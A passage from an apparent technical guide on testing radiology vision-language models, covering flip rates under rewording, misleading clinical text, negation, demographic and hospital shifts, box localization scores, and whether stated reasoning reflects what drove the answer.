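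The final test should send faulty files through the whole chain, from the archive to the radiologist's screen, because the drafting software may drop a warning before the radiologist sees it. For blank, corrupt and mismatched files, a few dozen examples will show whether the checks work, and the pass mark can be zero failures. Blur, cropping and false premises require judgement, and the hospital should base the number of these cases on the failure rate it wants to rule out. The same run should include several hundred ordinary X-rays, some of them slightly imperfect, to measure how often the system refuses an image that a radiologist would have read.

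## Testing whether results hold when wording, patient history, hospital or patient group changes

Testing a system with one prompt on one set of X-rays measures only how that combination performs. In daily use, doctors word their requests differently, old reports come attached, and the department buys new machines or takes in different patients. Two kinds of test cover these changes. A *stability test* changes something that has no bearing on the diagnosis and checks that the answer for the same patient stays the same. A *transfer test* runs the system on other patients or equipment and checks whether its accuracy holds, since the answers themselves will differ with the patients.

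Stability tests take much less work than transfer tests. They compare the system's outputs with each other, so a tester can run them without knowing the correct diagnosis. A transfer test needs new labelled cases from every hospital and patient group of interest.

### Flip rates and equivalent inputs

| Change | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated run | The identical input, sent again | Same findings |
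| Wording | "Pneumothorax?" becomes "collapsed lung?" | Same findings |
| Option order | "A or B" becomes "B or A" | Same choice |
| Image order | The slices of a scan run from bottom to top | Same findings on the same side |
| Irrelevant history | An old knee report comes attached | Same findings |
| Stated sex or ethnicity | Only that word changes | Same findings, unless it bears on the diagnosis |
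| Negation | "Is there an effusion?" becomes "Is effusion absent?" | The opposite answer |

For every row except the last, the basic measure is the *flip rate*, the share of answers that change. Its value depends on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester runs a model on 100 X-rays, each with an original request and four rewordings. If 24 of the 400 reworded runs give a different answer, and these affect 15 of the X-rays, the flip rate is 6% per rewording but 15% per X-ray. Some flips correct an error, so the tester should also count the harmful ones separately. If 80 of the original answers were right and 8 of those turned wrong under at least one rewording, the harmful flip rate is 10%.

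The hard part is making sure that two inputs are equivalent. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) started from 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from Boston, Spain and Vietnam, and used GPT-4 to write several rewordings of each. It kept a rewording only if GPT-5-mini classified it as having the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray, which left 92,856 rewordings. A model from another company agreed with 91.6% of GPT-5-mini's classifications in a sample of 500.

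The rule is good, but a language model may apply it too loosely. The set treats "Is there any sign of X?" as equivalent to "Is there X?", although the first could prompt a "yes" on weaker evidence. Rewordings of this type caused flips 25–35% of the time, compared with 6–8% for synonyms such as "collapsed lung". Some of those flips may be reasonable responses to a slightly different question.

A hospital can take rewordings from real requests in its archive and ask two radiologists whether they would answer the original and reworded versions differently for any X-ray. They would probably answer "?Pneumothorax" and "rule out pneumothorax" the same way. Adding "sudden chest pain" would change their answers for some X-rays, because that symptom makes pneumothorax more likely.

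When testing drafted reports, the tester should compare findings rather than sentences. A finding that appears, disappears or switches between left and right counts as a flip. A change from "no pneumothorax" to "possible pneumothorax" should be counted separately. Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded the 3.2–8.7% of responses that their software could not read as yes or no, including answers such as "possibly", so their rates do not capture such changes.

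### Repeating the identical input

A model can give different answers to the same input. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026), in *Conviction Without Evidence*, gave a leading model the 60 Italian examination questions from their earlier study twice, with the same prompts and the temperature set to zero. The two runs disagreed on three questions (5%) when the model had the image and on five (8%) when it had a blank one. Small rounding differences in a supplier's computers can probably change the answer when two options are nearly tied, even at a temperature of zero, which in theory removes chance.

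This background rate is the minimum to expect in every other flip test. If 6% of answers change after rewording and 5% change when the input is repeated unchanged, the rewording has had very little effect. The tester should repeat the original input as many times as there are rewordings, because four attempts offer more chances for a random flip than one. Sixty questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a hospital needs to measure it on the product it intends to buy.

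### Wording, label order and slice order

The models that Sadanandan and Behzadan tested changed their answers for between 3.3% and 36.8% of rewordings, depending on the model. MedGemma 1.5 changed its answer for about 12% of rewordings on the data from each of the three countries. Radiologists using such a model could get different answers about the same X-ray because they phrase their questions differently.

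The order in which a model receives a scan's images is another source of instability. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) used brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had metastases from a cancer elsewhere. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed each diagnosis. The models could name either disease or answer "unsure", and any change among these three answers counted as a flip.

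The researchers reversed the slices, swapped the order in which the prompt named the two diseases, or reworded the prompt. The results below are for T2 scans, on which fluid and swelling look bright.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Flips, slices reversed | Flips, labels swapped | Flips, prompt reworded | Correct diagnoses lost after label swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.3% | 21.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 5 of 57 |
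| GPT-5.4 | 52.2% | 14.4% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 2 of 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 45.6% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 5 of 41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 47.8% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 27.8% | 24 of 43 |

MedGemma, the only medical model of the four, was by far the least stable. Writing "metastasis or glioblastoma" instead of "glioblastoma or metastasis" changed its answer for two in three patients. Flip rates were mostly lower on scans taken after contrast dye was injected, but swapping the labels still changed 59.1% of MedGemma's answers.

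The smaller rates call for more caution. Reversing the contrast scans changed 5.6% of GPT-5.4's diagnoses, no more than Felizzi and colleagues saw between identical runs of a model on a different task. Khoramfar and colleagues relied on a temperature of zero to limit random variation, so chance could explain some of the lower figures, though not MedGemma's.

GPT-5.4's results also show why accuracy is a poor substitute for the flip rate. Reversing the order of the T2 slices changed 13 of its 90 diagnoses. Ten went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 52% to 60%. By accuracy alone, the reversal looks like an improvement, but a doctor has no reason to trust a diagnosis that depends on slice order. After the same reversal, GPT-5.4 also switched the side on which it placed the lesion in 20.5% of T2 cases, although no image had been mirrored.

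Khoramfar and colleagues also shuffled the slices at random, which changed up to 57.8% of MedGemma's answers. I would not count this as a plain stability test, because shuffling destroys the continuity between neighbouring slices, which radiologists also use. Reversing the slice order is the fairer test because it keeps neighbouring slices together.

### Clinical text that contradicts the image

Requests and old reports can be wrong, out of date or about another patient. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, using a balanced set of 1,000 cases with clinical text. When they replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 17%.

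These scores are almost exactly what a program that ignored the X-ray would get. Both models also scored 83% from the text alone. A reader who uses only the text and judges it correctly 83% of the time will be right 17% of the time when the text suggests the wrong answer.

Restrepo and colleagues also kept the text and swapped the X-ray for one of the opposite class, and GPT-5 still scored 82%. In both this condition and the one where it scored 18%, the text and the X-ray disagree, and only the label used for scoring differs. The two scores are therefore one result, that GPT-5 followed the text in about 82% of these conflicts, although Restrepo and colleagues present the contrast between them as evidence that text matters more than images.

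They describe their other measure, the *negative flip rate*, as the share of correct answers that become wrong, and report 66% for Gemini 3 Pro under contradictory text. But the model's accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so at least about 80% of its correct answers became wrong. The 66% figure makes sense only if the denominator is all cases.

Following the text was reasonable in ordinary circumstances, because GPT-5 scored only 67% from the X-rays alone and the text was more likely to be right when the two disagreed. But this does not justify following the text when drafting reports. Doctors order X-rays to find out something the notes do not already establish, so a draft that repeats the notes falsely appears to confirm them.

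Irrelevant text reduced accuracy less, at least for the stronger models. Restrepo and colleagues attached up to five invented reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI. With all five attached, accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, but from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5. A hospital whose software automatically fetches earlier reports should therefore test models with the number and type of reports the software will fetch.

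They also measured how consistently each model answered four equivalent prompts, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the experiment with conflicting text, GPT-5 scored 0.753 and MedGemma 1.5 scored 0.420. If a model calls half of the X-rays abnormal, two prompts would get the same answer about 88% of the time from GPT-5 and 71% from MedGemma 1.5. GPT-5 scored 0.947 in the experiment with irrelevant reports, so a model's stability also depends on what else is in its input.

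### Stated sex and ethnicity

A request usually gives the patient's age and sex, and the attached notes may mention ethnicity. A tester can change these details while keeping the same image. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* describes such a test of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 published diagnostic puzzles, each in eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with a basic prompt, and in none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. This is promising, though a lack of significant differences does not prove that the models were equally accurate for every group.

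*Hearsay* (2026) found that demographic words also affect the diagnoses models give when they receive no image. If an upload fails, a model could therefore invent a reading that varies with the patient's stated group.

A change in the patient's stated age or sex should sometimes change the suggested diagnosis. Some diseases are much more common in one sex or at certain ages, and a radiologist would reasonably rank the possible diagnoses differently. The description of what is visible in the image should stay the same, so a tester should score the findings separately from the suggested diagnosis.

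### Negation

Much of a normal chest X-ray report consists of negatives, such as "no pneumothorax" and "no effusion". Losing or adding a "no" reverses the meaning. In the MIT-led study *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested earlier contrastive models, which match images to sentences. On four-option multiple-choice questions about everyday images, most scored near the 25% expected from guessing. Two medical models, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, had to choose between "This image shows lung opacity" and "This image does not show lung opacity". Their accuracy was 15.8% and 33.2% lower, respectively, than on a control question without negation.

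These models handle negation poorly because they place "a dog" and "no dog" at almost the same spot in their numerical space, so an image of a dog fits both. *NAST* (Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti, 2026) confirmed the weakness in seven medical models of this type, using fairer pairs of phrases. Two radiologists helped to match each negative phrase with a positive one of the same meaning, such as "no cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size". All seven models did worse on the negative version.

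Results for contrastive models may not hold for models that write text, because the two work differently. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked text-writing models which finding was present on a chest X-ray. The options included the correct finding, such as "consolidation", and its negation, "no consolidation". MedGemma-4B chose the negation in 153 of 235 questions, the larger MedGemma-27B in 105 and GPT-4o in 25.

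Negated wording explains only part of MedGemma-4B's errors. When Fang and colleagues removed the negated option from a matched set of 210 questions, the model's accuracy rose from 30% to only 57%. They also wrote a rule that changes "no consolidation" to "consolidation" whenever the question asks for a present finding, which raised accuracy on the original test to 96.6%. The rule works because a negative can never be the right answer to such a question. It does not use the X-ray, so it could not determine whether "no consolidation" in a drafted report was true.

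Newer general models still have trouble with negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and counted how often a model repeated the answer it had correctly given to the positive version. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The questions included everyday images but no medical ones, and few doctors phrase requests this way.

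A useful test for a hospital is to ask the model two questions that require opposite answers, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Is this X-ray free of pneumothorax?". Answering "yes" to both is a contradiction, whatever the X-ray shows. For a model that drafts reports, the tester can add "no history of pneumothorax" to the request and count how many drafts report a pneumothorax when the original draft for the same X-ray did not.

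### Stable answers that do not rest on the image

A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is using the image, since a program that always says "yes" has a flip rate of zero. On questions about whether a finding was present, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a flip rate of 9.4% for MedGemma-27B and 18.2% for MedGemma-4B, which makes the larger model look better. But when a blank image replaced the X-ray, the larger model also kept the same answer on 85.0% of the questions, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one. Some of the larger model's consistency probably came from relying on the question rather than the X-ray.

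Felizzi and colleagues used 60 examination questions. In ten earlier runs of each question, the model had answered 38 of them correctly every time, both with the real image and with a blank one. Its consistency on those questions therefore did not show whether it had used the image.

They then tested whether the model would keep its answers when challenged. In one set of runs they asked, "Are you sure of this answer? Reconsider carefully." At the first challenge, the model abandoned 62.5% of its answers when it had the real image and 51.8% when it had the blank. When the challenge claimed that three specialists agreed on another option, the figures were 94.4% and 98.1%. Pushing back would therefore not have helped a doctor distinguish answers based on the image from unfounded ones, and it would often have made the model abandon a correct answer.

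These results come mainly from one model and a small set of examination questions, many of which could be answered from the text alone. They are still a good reason to report a flip rate only alongside a test of whether answers depend on the image, such as the image swap.

### How a model learns a hospital's habits

Transfer tests are necessary because training rewards any clue that predicts the right answer, including clues unrelated to disease. For example, staff in many hospitals use portable X-ray machines at the bedside of patients too ill to stand. These machines leave traces in the image, and a model can learn to associate those traces with disease.

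Suppose the hospital that supplies the training data has 1,000 X-rays, half of them portable. An effusion appears on 200 of the portable X-rays and 50 of the others. A program that detected only whether the machine was portable, and reported an effusion whenever it was, would catch 200 of the 250 effusions. Its sensitivity would be 80%, its specificity 60% and its balanced accuracy 70%. At a second hospital that uses portable machines for everybody, it would report an effusion on every X-ray, and its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%, the same as guessing.

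An early study, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley et al., 2019), found that a conventional classifier relied largely on patient details and hospital circumstances, such as the scanner used, to detect fractures on hip X-rays. The classifier had a moderate AUROC of 0.78, which fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when the test cases were balanced on these factors.

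A vision-language model can learn such habits from the reports as well as the images. Radiologists at one hospital may mention every old scar while those at another leave out minor findings, and a model will learn either style as if it were information about the patients.

Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, looked for these effects across four public collections of chest X-rays. They trained small image classifiers on NIH data and tested them on CheXpert, which comes from another hospital. AUROC was 0.82 to 0.88, depending on how they prepared and trained the network. They compared training methods, so the results do not show how much accuracy was lost by changing hospitals.

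An image-text matching model trained on PadChest, a dataset from Spain, was tested on finding the right report for each X-ray in OpenI among 6,800 entries. The correct entry was among its top ten choices about 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.15% by chance. The model had barely learned the task even on PadChest, where the rate was only about 0.25% among 15,000 entries, so the OpenI result does not by itself show that performance collapsed under new conditions. The scoring also counted a report with identical wording as a miss if it belonged to another entry.

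Bouaziz and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover traces of an X-ray's source from the model's internal numbers. They call these traces proxies because the labels came from how the data were filed, not from confirmed hospitals. Recovering the traces also does not prove that the model used them. Methods that removed the traces reduced performance on the medical task too, which suggests that a developer cannot simply remove hospital-specific patterns without making the model worse at its medical task.

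None of these models writes reports. Sadanandan and Behzadan provide more direct evidence on text-writing models, although they set out to study wording.

| Model | Boston | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 88.3% | 59.0% | 57.2% |
| Same model, a few layers retrained | 89.9% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Same model, all layers retrained | 84.3% | 40.0% | 53.5% |

The two retrained versions were within six points of each other on the Boston questions and 42 points apart on the Spanish ones. A buyer who saw only the Boston results would have had little reason to expect the larger gap. The researchers derived the questions differently for each collection, which may explain part of the decline, so the table does not isolate the effect of the hospital.

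### Sex, age and ethnicity

Patients differ within a hospital as well as between hospitals. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) found that contrastive chest X-ray models missed disease more often in disadvantaged groups than radiologists did, and especially often in Black women. More recent results are mixed.

*Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) describes BiasCareVL, a model designed to reduce such gaps. Its accuracy across 26 diseases differed by less than 1.6 percentage points between men and women and by at most 1.2 points between Asian, Black and white patients. The largest gap between age groups was 5.7 points, with lower accuracy in the two oldest groups. For three human readers working without the model, the age gaps were 11.8 to 14.4 points. These figures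 are encouraging, but they come from the model's own developers, and sensitivity by group would be more informative than accuracy.

*FairLLaVA* (2026) gives examples in which an earlier model, LLaVA-Rad, drafted reports that named an important finding for a patient from one group but omitted the same finding for a patient from another. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

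Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used a better design to separate the effects of patient group and disease. If older patients in a test have more subtle findings, a model that does poorly on subtle findings may appear to discriminate by age. They drew 72 X-rays for each of the 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and the presence or absence of each finding, so that every group had the same mix of findings.

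They found no gap by sex or age after correcting for the number of comparisons. The test could reliably detect differences of about five percentage points or more, so smaller ones may exist. The oldest age band covered everyone over 60, because the data included only five X-rays with pneumonia from men over 80. A problem confined to very old patients, for whom BiasCareVL's accuracy also declined, could easily go undetected in such a wide band.

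A model can also show no gap between groups because it performs equally badly in all of them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed all 432 pneumothoraces in this test, so its sensitivity was zero for women, men and every age band. A tester should report each group's sensitivity and specificity as well as the gap between groups.

Models need a separate score for each clinical finding, because a hospital that chooses by overall accuracy could pick a model that misses more cases of a particular condition. In the same data, MedGemma-4B had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8% against 62.0% for Lingshu-7B, but it detected only 38% of pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs), while Lingshu-7B detected 67%.

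### Choosing sites and subgroups

An external site is more useful the more it differs from the training hospitals in ways that could affect results, such as the make of the machines, the share of portable X-rays, the language and style of requests, and how common and severe the diseases are. Three hospitals that share machines, protocols and radiologists are closer to one site than to three. At least one site should resemble the hospital that plans to use the system, and that hospital can extend the comparison in its own trial.

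The X-rays must also be new to the model, and developers train on the public collections. Bouaziz and colleagues left one of their encoders out of the OpenI comparison because it had been trained on OpenI. When a commercial product is built on another company's foundation model, a buyer usually can't check which X-rays the model was trained on, so unpublished ones are safer. Nobody should adjust the prompt or settings after seeing results from the new site, because the test would then no longer be external.

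Some measures will change even if the system performs equally well. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, 5% showed a pneumothorax and about 30% of the alarms were right. At a hospital where only 1% of X-rays show one, about 7% of the alarms would be right with the same sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore fairer measures for comparing hospitals, although they can also change if one hospital sees milder disease.

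Testers should choose subgroups based on the list of failures and the intended use, before looking at the results. The subgroups should always include sex and age, and ethnicity where records allow. Technical and clinical subgroups may matter more, such as portable X-rays, patients with implants, or small pneumothoraces without a chest drain. In a sample of 150 pneumothorax X-rays from the collection that Kale and Bajwa used, two models reported a drain in just over half. A good score on such data may not apply to untreated patients.

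The number of cases limits how many groups a tester can examine. Each group needs 184 cases if the pass mark is 90% and the true sensitivity is 95%. Six groups would therefore need about 1,100 cases, or 110,000 consecutive X-rays if the condition appears on 1% of them. Published tests often have far fewer cases. One set of marked X-rays in the swap audit by Lotfinia and colleagues contained 34 pleural effusions, 11 of them in women. One more miss among those 11 would lower the measured sensitivity for women by nine percentage points.

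Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a model performs equally well in 20 groups, independent tests at the usual 5% significance level will still flag at least one group 64% of the time. A sensible test plan names a few main groups, includes enough cases from each to determine whether the model passes, and treats results from other groups as leads to investigate. If a small group has an unexpectedly bad result, testers should collect more cases rather than dismiss it because the difference was not statistically significant.

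### A good average with a failing subgroup

Suppose a hospital tests a drafter on 400 X-rays that show a pneumothorax and requires a sensitivity reliably above 80%. The drafter catches 345, or 86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 89%, so it passes. The tester then divides the results by sex and by type of X-ray.

| | Fixed machine | Portable machine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 171 of 180 (95%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 195 of 220 (89%) |
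| Women | 114 of 120 (95%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 150 of 180 (83%) |
| All | 285 of 300 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 345 of 400 (86%) |

The drafter misses four in ten pneumothoraces on portable X-rays. The confidence interval for its detection rate on these X-rays is about 50% to 69%, well below the pass mark, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. The problem didn't show in the overall figure because three quarters of the cases came from fixed machines.

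Looking at sex alone would also have misled the tester. The drafter's sensitivity is the same for both sexes within each type of X-ray, but its overall sensitivity is 83% for women and 89% for men because a larger share of the women had portable X-rays. Retraining the model on more X-rays of women from fixed machines would not close this gap. Women at this hospital still have a higher rate of misses, so the gap matters for fairness even though sex is not the cause.

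The average also depends on where the hospital uses the drafter. In an intensive care unit where 90% of pneumothoraces appear on portable X-rays, its expected sensitivity would be 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95%, or 63.5%. The hospital could restrict the drafter to X-rays from fixed machines and have the software block the rest, or wait until the manufacturer has a version that passes on both types of X-ray.

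## Keeping evidence that lets someone check a single answer

Suppose a system drafts a report on a patient's chest X-ray in March. The draft says "no pneumothorax", the radiologist signs it, and two days later the patient returns with a collapsed lung. In September, a reviewer has to decide whether the draft was justified. The reviewer needs to know which image the system received, what else was in its input, what it wrote, what the radiologist changed, and whether the pneumothorax was visible at all. The product's test results can't replace this evidence, because a reviewer who knows the system's sensitivity is 95% still can't tell whether this patient was among the 5% of pneumothorax cases it misses.

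A product might offer the reviewer a marked region of the image, the model's written reasoning or a stored record of the case. The record is much more useful for checking a single answer, although the region and the reasoning are what doctors see on the screen, and both look like explanations.

### Measuring whether a box is in the right place

Localization usually means drawing a rectangle around the finding. To score it, a tester compares the model's box with one that a radiologist drew, using *intersection over union* (IoU):

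IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the radiologist's box is 100 pixels wide and 80 high, and the model draws a box of the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right and 20 too low. The two boxes share an area of 60 × 60 = 3,600 and together cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 3,600 = 12,400, so the IoU is 0.29, although on the screen this would look like a near miss. IoU is also low for boxes that are too big. If a model draws a 300 by 400 pixel box around a nodule that fits in a 40 by 40 pixel box, the IoU is only 1,600 ÷ 120,000, or 0.013, even though the model's box contains the whole nodule.

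In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models 418 requests such as "Locate the liver" for images from SLAKE, a dataset that includes boxes around organs and abnormalities. For comparison, they also scored a fixed box at the centre of every image.

| System | Mean IoU | Boxes with IoU of 0.5 or more | Mean IoU, smallest quarter of targets | Box on the wrong side |
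|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0.06 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.20 | 18.2% | 0.10 | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 0.03 | 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 3.6% | 0.02 | 5.4% |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.07 | 2.6% | – | – |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.05 | 0.0% | – | – |
| Fixed centre box | 0.10 | 2.6% | – | – |

Chen and colleagues describe every model as at or barely above the centre box. This slightly understates the result for GPT-5.5, which scored more than twice as high as the centre box, but even its boxes usually overlapped the target poorly. The models' boxes were worst on small targets, where they tended to cover the whole surrounding organ. Radiologists need little help finding an organ as large as the liver, so scores on the smallest quarter of targets are more useful, because they better indicate how a model would mark a nodule.

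The last column covers 56 requests that named a side, such as "Left Kidney". Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, but GPT-5.1 was wrong 75% of the time, which suggests a systematic error. It may have used the left of the picture, where radiologists expect the patient's right. GPT-5.5 made no side errors.

Some products give a location in words instead of drawing a box. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims by asking about a true location and then a false one, and gave credit only if the model got both right. Across all question types, including those not about location, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.3% on single questions to 55.6% on pairs. Most of that drop comes from requiring two correct answers, since a model that is right 76.3% of the time would get about 58% of pairs right if its errors were independent. But the pairs are easy to write,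 and a model that answers "yes" to both "Is the effusion on the left?" and "Is the effusion only on the right?" has shown that its stated location can't be relied on.

### What a box on the screen is worth

Having a model find the relevant region of an image and then answer from that region alone would let a reviewer know exactly what the answer rested on, but it can reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested the best case on 589 questions about anatomy and abnormalities, cropping each image to the correct box from the dataset so that the model could not look in the wrong place. Accuracy on questions with short fixed answers fell for all four models, from 84.8% to 66.8% for GPT-5.5 and by 0.9 to 11.5 percentage points for the others.

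They think the crop removed context that the models needed, such as neighbouring organs and clues that distinguish left from right. That is plausible, but the models may also have had little training on tightly cropped images. The study did not test crops of the same size from elsewhere in the image, which would have helped to separate the two explanations. Either way, a reviewer should have the full image with the box drawn on it, because a stored crop would leave out things that may have influenced the answer.

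A second experiment shows that a manufacturer could easily lose localization without noticing. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on medical questions and answers in three ways.

| Training | Usable boxes out of 418 | Mean IoU | SLAKE accuracy, short fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.11 | 64.6% |
| Answers only | 0 | – | 77.1% |
| Answers and boxes in random places | 418 | 0.02 | 79.7% |
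| Answers and correct boxes | – | 0.39 | 78.4% |

After training on answers alone, the model replied to every request for a box with words such as "Left Lung". Its answers had improved, so an accuracy test would have missed this failure. Training on misplaced boxes made the model draw a box every time, but almost always in the wrong place. Including correct boxes in about 15% of the training examples raised the IoU (the overlap between the model's box and the correct one) to 0.39 without hurting accuracy. Nearly half of the test images had also been in the training data, but the IoU was still 0.36 on the rest. Those images also came from SLAKE, so we can't assume the model would score the same on another hospital's X-rays.

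A buyer should therefore ask for localization results from the exact version on sale. Results for the foundation model are of little use, because the manufacturer's own training may have added or removed the ability to localize. The results should cover each urgent finding separately and report boxes on the wrong side. For a local check, two radiologists could each mark the finding on about 50 X-rays. It is fairer to compare the product's IoU with the IoU between the radiologists' boxes than with a perfect score of 1, particularly since radiologists in the swap audit by Lotfinia and colleagues judged fewer than half of a sample of existing boxes accurate. The set should also include X-rays without the finding, on which the product should draw nothing. Developers can train for this, and *LocAnyMed* (2026) describes a model that outputs "none" when the target is absent.

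Even an accurate box does not prove that the model based its answer on the marked region. The training experiment shows that drawing boxes and answering questions are partly separate skills. A model could answer from the request and then correctly mark the place where the disease it named usually appears. Software can instead calculate a region from the model's internal activity. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes a tool that maps each answer to the image regions that drove it, but the company calls its methods exploratory and does not present them as validated.

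Boxes are most useful for invented or misplaced findings, because a radiologist can look at the marked spot and see that nothing is there. They would not have helped the patient in March. The draft reported no pneumothorax, so the model had nothing to mark.

### Editing a stated reason to see whether the answer follows

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A reviewer might hope to read in it why the model missed the pneumothorax, but the model could have written a plausible justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Bhowal and Gir Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested this on LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B with questions about radiology images:

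1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another language model changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and notes which answer the edited version implies.
3. The tested model receives the same image and question with the edited reasoning, and gives only an answer.
4. The testers count how often the answer moves to the implied one.

In one test, the prompt presented the edited text as outside evidence. In the other, the edited text took the place of the model's own reasoning, and the model continued from it as if it had just written it.

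| Edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med follows | MedGemma follows |
|---|---|---|
| Presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Placed as the model's own words | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Own words, only presence or absence changed | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Own words, only left or right changed | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording a model's reasoning without changing a clinical fact altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the content of the edits. The stated reasoning clearly influences many answers. It is least reliable about left and right, where an error could lead to a drain being placed on the wrong side. However, the two figures for left and right are based on only 29 and 38 questions.

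Bhowal and Gir Mahanta go too far when they conclude that someone who reads such reasoning "is reading the thing that produced the answer". MedGemma kept its old answer in 38.4% of cases after its reasoning was edited to imply a different one. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, and a sentence such as "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged" practically answers a question about heart size, so a model that follows the edited sentence may be doing little more than repeating it.

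An answer can also follow from reasoning that has nothing to do with the image. LLaVA-Med's answers followed from its stated reasoning more often than MedGemma's did, yet in the swap audit it answered "yes" whatever the X-ray showed. Models can also write detailed findings when no image was supplied, and consistency with invented findings does not make an answer any better.

A reviewer also cannot determine how a model's reasoning affected its answer by quoting that reasoning back to it later, because the model may respond differently to quoted text. When the prompt introduced the edited text as "Your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in only 16.0% of cases, compared with 73.5% when the text replaced its reasoning.

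A model's reasoning may also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 simple pictures of polygons whose colour Qwen2.5-VL-7B had named correctly and added marks that pointed to a wrong answer. The model chose that answer 44 times, and 40 of those times its explanation did not mention the marks. When they also added a written hint pointing to the same answer, the model chose it 49 times but left both cues unmentioned only 6 times. Most of its explanations mentioned the hint but still omitted the marks.

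Polygons have little in common with radiology images, and other models in the study behaved differently. But "?pneumonia" in a doctor's request is also a hint, and so is an arrow drawn on the X-ray. If the model's reasoning doesn't mention the request, a reviewer cannot conclude that the request had no effect.

### When an explanation helps anyway

An explanation can help a reviewer even if it does not show what caused the answer, as long as it makes a claim the reviewer can check against the image. For example, if the explanation is "A thin line runs parallel to the right chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it," a radiologist can look for the line whether or not the model relied on it. "The overall appearance is consistent with infection" does not help in this way because it names no specific feature to look for.

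Written reasoning can also help classify errors. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists and cognitive psychologists used models' reasoning to develop categories of visible mistakes. Describing a shadow correctly but naming the wrong disease is a different problem from never mentioning the shadow, and the manufacturer would probably need different training data to fix each.

Such evidence helps only if someone checks it. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who received the model's full reasoning still confirmed every finding and saved a good deal of time, though much of the saving may have come from the structured report they were also given to copy and edit. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI that gave explanations lowered diagnostic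 accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias.

Asking a model for its reasoning can also make its answers worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that models often did worse on medical image questions when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. The researchers suspect that an early mistake in reading the image grows as the model reasons from it. A hospital that wants written reasoning for its records should therefore measure accuracy with step-by-step reasoning turned on, rather than turn it on after testing.

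### What to store

A record has to preserve the model's inputs and outputs so that the reviewer can look for the error in the right place, but it does not have to explain the model. The table lists what a model that drafts chest X-ray reports would need for this, though the law may require more.

| Item | What to store | What a reviewer can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Time, examination number, and the user or program that requested the draft | Who asked for the draft, and when |
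| Images | Archive identifier and checksum of every image, including earlier ones | Whether the model received the right X-ray |
| Preprocessing | Resizing, cropping and contrast settings, any slices or patches selected, checksum of the result | Whether the finding was still visible to the model |
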